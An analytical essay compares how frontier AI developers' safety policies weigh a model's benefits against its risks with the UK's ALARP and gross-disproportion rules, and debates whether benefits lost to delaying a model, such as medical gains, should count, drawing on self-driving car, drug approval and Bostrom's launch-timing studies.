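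Anthropic's policy is much more specific about evidence of risk than about evidence of benefit. A Risk Report has to describe the threats, the tests on each model, the safeguards and how well they work. The policy doesn't list equivalent evidence for benefits, such as forecasts of use in medicine or comparisons with older models. Outside reviewers can challenge the key claims, but Anthropic selects them for their experience in testing dangerous capabilities, so they may be much better placed to judge whether a model could help make a virus than whether it would speed up cancer research.

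The weighing of benefits against risks is also a weak check on a particular release because Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not expressly require a new account of the benefits. The published justification could therefore come months after the release.

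Google DeepMind weighs benefits more narrowly in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model that reaches a dangerous capability level needs adequate protection against theft of its weights. One way Google can meet this condition is to assess that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. For the separate condition on deployment safeguards, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, which similar models are already public, and how often people have misused such models, but it does not list benefits.

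But in a general note covering all these decisions, Google wants each safeguard to be proportionate to the expected impact of the model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Under the framework, the "appropriate governance function" makes the decision, but Google does not name a person or committee or describe what evidence of innovation that body should see.

| Developer | Limit that benefits cannot move | Where benefits or costs enter | Who decides |
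| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | As reasons for developing models | Leadership, advised by senior staff |
| Meta | Risk must fall to that of a "moderate or lower" model | In planning and the choice of safeguards | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Google DeepMind | The remaining risk must be "acceptable" | In publishing weights, and in judging whether safeguards are proportionate | An unnamed internal body |
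| Anthropic | None on overall risk, though it keeps existing protections against chemical and biological misuse as a minimum | In deciding whether the risks are justified | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

The developers also avoid some of the conflict by giving more access to users they trust. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests. Meta is considering reduced safeguards for vetted biologists and early access to hacking capabilities for companies that defend widely used software. Only people outside the scheme then lose benefits, as with the limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber features.

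### Where cost limits a safeguard

Of anything in the four policies, Google's choice of security levels comes closest to ALARP reasoning. Google uses a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect a model's weights against more capable thieves. Google added level 2+, which has extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reasoning about cost |
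| --- | --- | --- |
| Greatly assist serious cyberattacks | 2+ | Defences could adapt, so more security is probably not worth the cost to innovation |
| Manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale | 2+ | Harm is slower and society can respond, which counts against costly measures |
| Substantially accelerate AI research | 3 | Theft would be serious, but the weights matter less without the systems around them |
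| Fully automate AI research | 4 | Exceptional security is needed despite possibly substantial costs to innovation |

Google accepts a higher cost as the potential harm grows, which agrees with Tucker's remark in Edwards. One clause in Meta's framework does the opposite. Meta promises tighter control over access to the weights of high-risk models without mentioning cost, but for critical models, which are more dangerous, it promises to prevent theft and tampering only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

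"Commercially practicable" sounds like "reasonably practicable", but it leaves out the comparison with risk. A company could call a measure commercially impracticable because it would make the model unprofitable, even if the measure prevented a disaster. Meta may have meant something milder, and it reduces this problem by allowing development of a critical model only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels.

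### Proposals from researchers

Academic work on AI risk has concentrated on showing that risk is low enough. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed that companies should state how much risk is too much. For example, a threshold might be that an AI system must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Because nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably, they recommended using these thresholds to set limits on dangerous capabilities, then relying mainly on those limits. They thought regulators were ultimately the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds.

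Under this proposal, a developer would withhold a model or add safeguards whenever the model exceeded the limit, without weighing lost revenue or delayed medicine against the risk. Those losses could matter earlier, if whoever set the limit accepted a higher risk to avoid them. Setting the limit this way resembles the justification step in British radiation law.

Safety cases leave benefits out for a different reason. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, some of them at GovAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to add unacceptable cyber risk. If the argument succeeds, there is little risk to weigh against the benefits. If it fails, the developer needs a different argument, such as that its safeguards would stop misuse.

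The University of York's *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, proposes safety cases that are balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity, and acknowledges that they may conflict. A grounded case follows established safety practice, including keeping precautions in proportion to risk. The benefit a patient loses when a model is delayed would fit naturally into the balanced part. Whoever judges the case would then see the loss, but the developer could not count it as a cost in an ALARP calculation.

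None of these three works appears to settle whether a developer's forgone benefits count as part of the sacrifice in the gross disproportion test. The developers' policies do not address the question either, so the comparison with HSE's rules has to start from the reasons the developers give.

### How the developers' reasoning would fare under HSE's rules

In 2026, Google published a recommendation of security level 2+ for AI models that greatly assist cyberattacks. It accepted that well-resourced states might want to steal such a model, but considered higher security probably unwarranted because of the cost.

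Google argues in part that the extra security would remove less risk, because it expects that defenders could use AI too and that society would adapt after a theft. HSE would allow this argument, since a measure that prevents less harm is worth less. But Google would have to prove it, including by showing how quickly defenders would adapt compared with how quickly thieves could attack.

The cost to innovation is harder to defend. Google could count its own extra spending and the output it lost if stricter access rules slowed its researchers, but not slower progress at other companies or in science generally. It would also need to show that the costs were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and "likely not warranted" suggests an ordinary weighing of costs against benefits.

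Suppose, with invented figures, that moving to level 3 would cost Google £50 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 1%. If a theft would cause £2 billion of harm, the extra security would reduce expected harm by £20 million a year. The cost is 2.5 times the benefit, so the measure would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but Google would have to adopt it under a disproportion factor of 10.

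Google presents the security levels as the minimum for the whole field and says its own security may often exceed them. It also says the recommendations will be of limited use unless every frontier developer follows them. HSE would accept that point only to the extent that other companies' weaker security reduced the amount of risk Google's own measure removed. It would not accept their weaker security as a defence in itself.

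Anthropic's weighing would fail for a more basic reason: it compares a model's benefits with its risks, while the gross disproportion test compares a safeguard's cost with the harm it prevents. Suppose that over a year a model would bring the world £1 billion of benefits and cause £200 million of expected harm. Anthropic could reasonably conclude in a Risk Report that the benefits justify the release. Now suppose that a £20 million safeguard would remove £150 million of the harm. The benefits exceed the risks with or without the safeguard, so Anthropic's conclusion would be the same. Under the gross disproportion test, the developer must install the safeguard because £20 million is much less than the £150 million of harm it prevents.

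Anthropic's question is close to the one in the tolerability of risk framework, except that Anthropic's executives answer it about their own products. Anthropic relies on other parts of its policy for further safeguards, mainly published goals that it calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". It accepts that working toward these goals can require sacrifices and conflict with its commercial priorities, and it publishes them partly to make sure the work happens anyway. Publishing goals is a reasonable way to motivate a company, but it would not show that Anthropic had taken every reasonably practicable measure.

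The two approaches also give different answers about a delay. In the running example, the delay prevents £100 million of harm but leaves patients £90 million worse off. If other users also lost £60 million beyond what they would have paid, the public would lose £150 million in total. That is more than the harm prevented, even before counting the developer's lost income, so weighing benefits to the world favours release. The gross disproportion test, with a factor of 10, would still require the delay.

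Google's clause on publishing weights would conflict most sharply with the gross disproportion test. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring outside researchers £300 million of benefits and cause £200 million of expected harm, partly because, as Google notes, people with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. The clause would let Google publish because the benefits outweigh the risks, provided it also judged the remaining risk from deployment acceptable.

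Suppose instead that Google kept the weights private and sold access through its own servers, which would cut the harm to £50 million. The researchers would lose some of their £300 million, but HSE would not let Google count that loss. Google itself might lose only £10 million of related business, or even gain overall, because it would be selling something it had planned to give away. Giving up £10 million to prevent £150 million of harm is plainly reasonably practicable. The more generous a release is, the less the developer loses by withholding it, so the test would be strictest for models that developers intend to give away.

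## Should the public's forgone benefits be counted?

When a government decides how much AI risk to accept, it has good reason to count the benefits the public loses if a model is delayed or withheld. A developer deciding whether to take one more precaution normally shouldn't count them. Deaths the model could have prevented are the difficult case, because a rule that ignores them can require a delay that leads to more deaths than it prevents. People who write about risk take roughly four positions: count none of the public's losses, count all of them, count them only when government decides which risks are tolerable, or count lives but not money. All four are compatible with the present rules on the developer's own lost income.

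### Four positions

HSE and ONR count none of the public's losses because they read the duty as covering only the dutyholder's own sacrifice. The legal scholar Gregory Keating makes a moral argument for a similar result in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*. American health and safety law often requires more precaution than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would, and critics call this irrational because they think only welfare matters. Keating replies that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits because of the value of people's autonomy. On this view, a factory cannot justify poisoning its neighbours on the grounds that it sells cheaper paint to everyone else.

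The argument works well against counting profit or convenience, but less well against counting medical benefits, since a patient who dies of an untreated disease loses as much autonomy as a neighbour who dies of poisoning. Leaving the patient out also requires believing that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Many people believe this, and it fits the 1974 Act's concern with risks that employers create, but it needs a separate defence.

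Social cost-benefit analysis counts the public's forgone benefits because it adds up gains and losses to everyone. It approves a precaution only if the gains are at least as large as the losses. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), a paper about using complex models in safety-critical engineering, applies some of this thinking to ALARP. It includes a model's "downstream benefits" when comparing approaches, and warns that too much pessimism prevents advances that could help society and too much optimism makes catastrophic failures more likely.

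In the running example, a ten-week delay prevents £100 million of harm but costs the developer £160 million, patients £90 million and other users £60 million. Counting all £310 million of these losses leaves a net loss of £210 million, which favours releasing the model on time. A full count also includes competitors' gains. If competitors earned £100 million from the developer's lost customers, society's net loss would fall to £110 million.

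Under the third position, government weighs the public's benefits once, when it decides which risks are tolerable. The developer must then take every reasonably practicable precaution and cannot raise those benefits again. British law already works this way for new types of nuclear reactor. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says that anyone who sets a limit through cost-benefit analysis must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the cost of precautions matters, and how to handle uncertainty. Few regulators appear to have done this systematically.

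Maritime regulators are a partial exception. They set a target for how much benefit to society is needed to outweigh one death, using companies' revenues to measure the benefit. They derived the target from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. If aviation earned £50 million per death (an invented figure), a type of ship that earned £1 billion a year would meet the target with up to 20 expected deaths a year. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI models, especially those that developers give away.

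The fourth position counts forgone lives but not forgone money. Chemical engineers have long argued over a similar idea. In one dispute, critics alleged that building equipment to reduce benzene vapour would, on average, kill more people than the cleaner air would save. One proposal was to add a second check to ALARP, on whether a safety measure improves safety overall.

Comparing deaths with deaths is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to put a price on life. But lives and money are hard to separate. A country that becomes poorer may spend less on health care, so a large economic loss can also lead to deaths. Supporters would need a rule for which deaths to count, perhaps only those from diseases that the model would help doctors treat.

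### The conflict with cost-benefit analysis

Even if forgone benefits aren't counted, ALARP and cost-benefit analysis disagree about how much a company should spend on safety, because the gross disproportion test requires some measures that cost more than they are worth. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) try to resolve this conflict in *ALARP—What does it really mean?*

Jones-Lee and Aven point to practical advantages of the stricter test. It makes a company less likely to avoid making an improvement by overstating the cost, and it gives the company a reason to find the cheapest effective method or redesign the system, because it will probably have to make the improvement anyway. On this reasoning, a regulator that cares only about total welfare might still choose gross disproportion, because the companies supplying the figures have an interest in the result.

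Weighting gains and losses by income can also narrow the gap. Jones-Lee and Aven consider weights that are higher for people with lower incomes. Suppose a measure costs shareholders £3 million and protects low-paid workers from £1 million of harm. If each pound counts for 0.5 when shareholders lose it and 1.5 when workers gain it, the weighted cost and benefit are both £1.5 million. The measure would then pass a cost-benefit analysis even though it costs three times its unweighted benefit.

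In *ALARP in Engineering*, a 2023 paper on tunnel and fire safety, Alakbarli, Hamedanian and Guarascio object that such weights are highly subjective and that the most efficient safety measure is not always the cheapest. Both points are fair, but neither undermines the concern about overstated costs.

These reasons for a high disproportion factor apply mainly to the dutyholder's money. They are weaker reasons to discount a patient's death by a factor of 10, since the patient is probably not richer than the people the delay protects, and any exaggeration would come from the developer, not the patient. Someone could therefore accept gross disproportion for lost income and still think a life lost to the delay should count the same as a life the delay protects.

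Counting lives on both sides would also remove a way for regulators to compensate for setting the value of a life too low. In a 2015 paper, staff at California's utilities regulator, CPUC, noted that a regulator can choose the value of a life and the disproportion factor together, so that a high factor makes up for a low value. That works if all the lives are on the safety side. If lives the model would have saved count as a cost, halving the value of a life and doubling the factor gives protected lives the same weight as before but halves the weight of the lives forgone.

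### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

The best-known numerical argument for counting the benefits lost to delay concerns self-driving cars. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the American road safety agency, said that 35,200 people had died on the country's roads the year before, and asked how many more would die while regulators waited for perfect cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND tried to answer that question in *The Enemy of Good* (2017).

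RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* uses a model to compare road deaths over time under different rules for selling highly automated cars. The rules allowed sales once the cars were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The comparison covered 500 scenarios, which varied how the cars were introduced, how widely people adopted them and how quickly they improved.

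Over the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths in any scenario, and its effect ranged from a similar number of deaths to more than half a million additional ones. The early rule also saved more lives over the short term in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, which gives the short term as 15 years and the long term as 30.

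Most of that gain cannot come from the 10% advantage itself. If such cars did a tenth of all driving, they would prevent about 1% of deaths, or roughly 350 a year. The larger totals depend on cars improving faster because more of them are on the road. The equivalent assumption for an AI model would be that releasing it early makes later models safer. That might be true of ordinary errors that users report, but it is much less convincing for a flaw that could cause a disaster the first time somebody exploits it.

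Road data since 2017 are encouraging about the cars' safety but do not test RAND's conclusion. A study involving staff from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It reported 85% fewer crashes causing a suspected serious injury or worse. At the American average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over that distance, so it is too short to reveal much about fatal crashes.

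Waymo also expanded slowly, from a few cities, so its record does not show what would have happened if millions of people had bought cars that drove only 10% more safely than they did. An early accident can hold the technology back. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi business. An estimate of the benefits lost to delay should include the delays that a bad early release can cause.

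RAND's comparison is also easier to make than one for a general-purpose AI model. Self-driving cars replace human drivers, whose rate of fatal crashes is well known, and both endanger much the same people. A general-purpose model rarely replaces a single activity with a known death rate, and its worst risks differ in kind from those of existing activities.

### Slow drug approval

Drug regulators face the same choice with better evidence. If they approve a drug too early, it may injure patients, and if they approve it too late, patients who could have taken it die. The first mistake is easier to see because its victims took the drug, while deaths caused by a late approval look like ordinary deaths from disease.

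In 1992 the United States began charging drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that getting new drugs to patients sooner had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most about 56,000 years of life had been lost, even if the faster reviews caused all the harm from drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons.

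The study is good evidence that administrative delay can kill people, and that researchers can measure the effect afterwards. But the fees funded more reviewers, and the drugs had already been through clinical trials. The AI equivalent would be hiring more testers so that a ten-week evaluation takes five weeks. HSE would expect this anyway, because a dutyholder must keep the cost of a safety measure to what is necessary. The study gives less support for releasing a model without the evaluation.

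Drug trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance of finding that a useless drug works. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated what that chance should be if regulators weighed the harm of approving a bad drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and hard to treat, the best figure was between about 24% and 28%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the convention.

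Their result supports counting forgone lives, but not a general preference for speed. For an AI model, it suggests that early access should go to people with a serious need and few alternatives. Releasing a model to a hospital's cancer researchers first would fit this better than releasing it to everyone at once.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Nick Bostrom makes the most ambitious case for counting forgone lives. His 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to having risky heart surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a successful launch could prevent most of these deaths. He considers only people alive today.

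In his timing model, people can wait while researchers make the AI safer. It keeps his assumptions of 40 more years of life without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one, which correspond to yearly death rates of 2.5% and about 0.07%, and a failed launch still kills everyone. The best time to wait is:

best wait = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (0.025 + r) ÷ (0.025 − 0.0007)]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened now, and r measures how fast safety work reduces it. If the chance of catastrophe falls by half each year, r is about 0.69. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

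| Chance of catastrophe now | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year | Falls by 90% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only when the danger is high and safety work is steady but slow. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough. If it hardly improves, waiting achieves little unless the risk is high enough that nobody should launch.

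Bostrom assumes a constant 2.5% yearly death rate, which overstates the harm of short delays. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or around 0.8% of the world's population. Bostrom's rate would mean more than 200 million. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most people alive today will die decades from now. At a death rate of 0.8%, the best delay for a 5% risk that halves each year rises from seven months to a little over two years.

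In Bostrom's model, the best launch date usually moves later if people care less about years far in the future. It moves later again if they value extra years less the more they already have, and earlier if life after the launch is much better. He also expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, so he recommends building it quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely. A developer that held back a finished model for a few months of tests would be acting much as he advises.

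In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits Bostrom's advice about development better than his advice about the final pause. Another critic expects people to quote Bostrom's calculation in support of acceleration, even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. In the same online discussion, Bostrom replied that the existing-people view is not his full moral position, and that it is worthwhile to study a complicated question one part at a time.

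The conclusion depends largely on the choice to ignore future people. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worth it for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. So counting everybody's losses does not automatically favour speed, and a government would have to say whose losses it was counting.

### The developer as judge of its own case

A developer that counts the public's forgone benefits is also the one estimating them, and it earns money if the estimate is high. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, but selfish people who want to survive should accept more. Even honest executives who expect to benefit personally from advanced AI might therefore take risks that the public should refuse.

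One reply is that dutyholders already estimate their own costs and must prove their case. The disproportion factor also means that some exaggeration won't change the outcome. Suppose a delay removes £10 million of risk and actually costs the developer £40 million. With a factor of 10, the limit is £100 million, so the developer would have to exaggerate its costs by more than £60 million to avoid the delay.

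That protection mostly disappears if the developer can subtract forgone lives from the risk that the delay removes. In the same example, claiming a little over £6 million of forgone health benefits would be enough, because the net risk reduction would fall below £4 million, and ten times that is less than the developer's real cost. The position that counts lives but not money is therefore the most vulnerable to self-serving estimates if the developer does the counting.

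A better reply is to have someone other than the developer weigh the benefits. Medicines regulators already judge benefits without taking the manufacturer's word for them, and Parliament could give an AI regulator the same task. This would answer most of the objection, although the regulator would still depend on the developer for information about an unreleased model. It also supports the third position, since the problem is who weighs the benefits.

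### Who takes the risk and who benefits

A chemical plant's neighbours may breathe its fumes while its customers live hundreds of miles away. Cost-benefit analysis adds their gains and losses together, so a large gain for customers can outweigh a death among the neighbours, who never agreed to the exchange. Keating's priority for avoiding harm is attractive partly because it gives those neighbours a claim that customers can't override by outnumbering them.

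With a general-purpose AI model, many people would be in both groups, but their interests would still differ. On Bostrom's assumptions, an 85-year-old with a yearly death risk of about 9% has a 1.7% chance of dying during a ten-week delay, compared with about 0.013% for a healthy 20-year-old. The older person would want the delay only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by at least around 1.7 percentage points, while a reduction less than a hundredth as large would be enough for the younger person.

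Bostrom argues that a policy that gives priority to the worst-off should favour speed, because old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch. This assumes that they would receive the benefits. People in a country with few hospitals could be exposed to an engineered epidemic as soon as anyone released it, while a new cancer drug might take years to reach them.

The best reply to the distribution objection is that ignoring forgone benefits also distributes losses unfairly, because those losses fall on patients who have no say in the delay. A limit on individual risk would protect the people most exposed, as HSE's tolerability limits already do, while letting government weigh the benefits when the risk is below that limit. Evidence on who uses earlier models, and who gets the resulting treatments, would show how much weight the objection deserves in a particular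 case.

### Checking claims about benefits

An engineer can support the cost of a new valve with a supplier's quotation, but no such quotation exists for a cure that scientists have not yet discovered. To value that cure, a regulator would have to judge how likely the discovery was, when it would happen without the model, and how many patients would receive the treatment.

But the other figures in the calculation can be almost as hard to check. HSE already accepts claims about lost production, which depend on sales forecasts. Estimates of catastrophic risk are worse. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examines the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, points out that a very low estimate is only as reliable as the argument behind it. The real chance of disaster is:

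chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound + chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed

Suppose a developer argues that its model has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the developer's figure. For the collider, the paper calculates that even if the chance of a flawed argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% for the risk to be worth taking.

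The same reasoning applies to a forecast of benefits, since the argument for it could be flawed and the actual gain much smaller than the developer claims. A regulator could check these claims the way it checks costs, by demanding evidence, testing assumptions and comparing earlier forecasts with what happened. It could also count only benefits already measured with a similar model. That would leave out some real discoveries, but it would prevent a developer from winning its case by speculating about a cure for cancer.

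### Postponed benefits and irreversible disasters

A delayed model can still be released later, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. This is the strongest reason to treat the two losses differently, and it clearly holds when the forgone benefits are money and convenience. Someone who gets a better writing assistant ten weeks late loses little beyond ten weeks' use of it.

People who die while waiting for a model's benefits lose those benefits permanently. Around 12 million people die worldwide in any ten weeks, but a delay is responsible only for the deaths the model would have prevented. If a treatment would save 5,000 people a year and the delay postpones its arrival by ten weeks, about 960 people die who would otherwise have been saved. Those deaths may occur years after the delay, in the weeks when the treatment would otherwise already have been available. If the treatment's clinical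 trial would have started on the same date anyway, the delay causes no additional deaths.

Deaths in an accident that would kill 1,000 people are no more permanent than deaths the withheld model could have prevented, so irreversibility gives no reason to count only the accident's deaths. Irreversibility matters more for a disaster from which society could not recover, such as human extinction, because that would also remove every chance to correct the mistake and every benefit later models could have brought.

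Some writers treat such a loss as infinite. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about fears that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth, shows that cost-benefit analysis then breaks down, because any chance of disaster above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, outweighs every finite benefit. The article contrasts this with the judge Richard Posner, who valued human extinction at $600 trillion and called the figure very conservative. At that value, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $60 million, which a larger benefit could outweigh.

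*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for frontier AI, acknowledges that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite, and suggests that ALARP eases the problem. But ALARP seems to help only if someone first gives the catastrophe a finite value. If the harm is infinite, no cost can be grossly disproportionate to reducing its probability, and the developer would have to delay for as long as waiting reduced the risk at all. CPUC staff similarly noted that a rule of "no accidents ever allowed" would require utilities to spend without limit.

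An indefinite pause can also be hard to reverse. Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban in practice, and that computing power could build up during a pause and make later progress more dangerous. These risks are much smaller when one developer delays one model for a fixed period, so they would need more weight in a decision about a worldwide ban.

### Where the positions part

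Supporters of the four positions could agree on all the numbers in the running example and still disagree about the delay. Evidence can settle only some of the questions that divide them.

| Question | Who answers yes | Evidence that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is failing to prevent a death as bad as causing one? | Those who count everything, and those who count lives | None directly, since the question is moral |
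| Can the developer judge the benefits fairly? | Those who would let it count them in an ALARP case | Its past forecasts, compared with results |
| Should lost money offset lives? | Those who count everything | Studies of how far economic losses shorten lives |
| Does a short delay cost lives? | Those who think forgone lives matter in practice | Measured health gains from the new model over existing ones |

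Data on the last question could change how much the dispute matters in practice. If a ten-week delay leads to almost no deaths, people who count those deaths as costs and people who don't will usually reach the same decision.

Some AI systems have already produced measurable medical gains. In Sweden's MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, 2025 results showed that AI-supported breast screening found 29% more cancers than standard screening and reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. In results from early 2026, cancers appeared between screenings at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This showed that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening, but not that it saved lives. The trial used specialised software, so delaying a frontier model would not have held it back.

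A study in Nairobi comes closer to the case of a general-purpose model. Penda Health, which runs clinics there, worked with OpenAI to give clinicians an assistant based on GPT-4o and compared almost 40,000 patient visits with and without it. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the assistant. The study found no statistically significant improvement in how patients said they felt afterwards.

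Drug discovery moves more slowly. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of a lung disease drug it had designed with AI. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The trial had only 71 patients, and its results came out about four years after Insilico chose the compound. Bostrom also expects near-superintelligent AI to reduce death rates slowly at first, because new treatments need long trials and then time to reach patients.

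None of these studies compares a new frontier model with the one it replaced, so they don't show whether delaying a release would lead to deaths. GPT-4o was more than a year old when the Nairobi results came out, and a clinic could have kept using it while OpenAI held back a successor. To show that a delay would lead to deaths, a developer would have to run a similar study with both models, measure how many more errors the new one prevents, and estimate how many of those errors would have been fatal.
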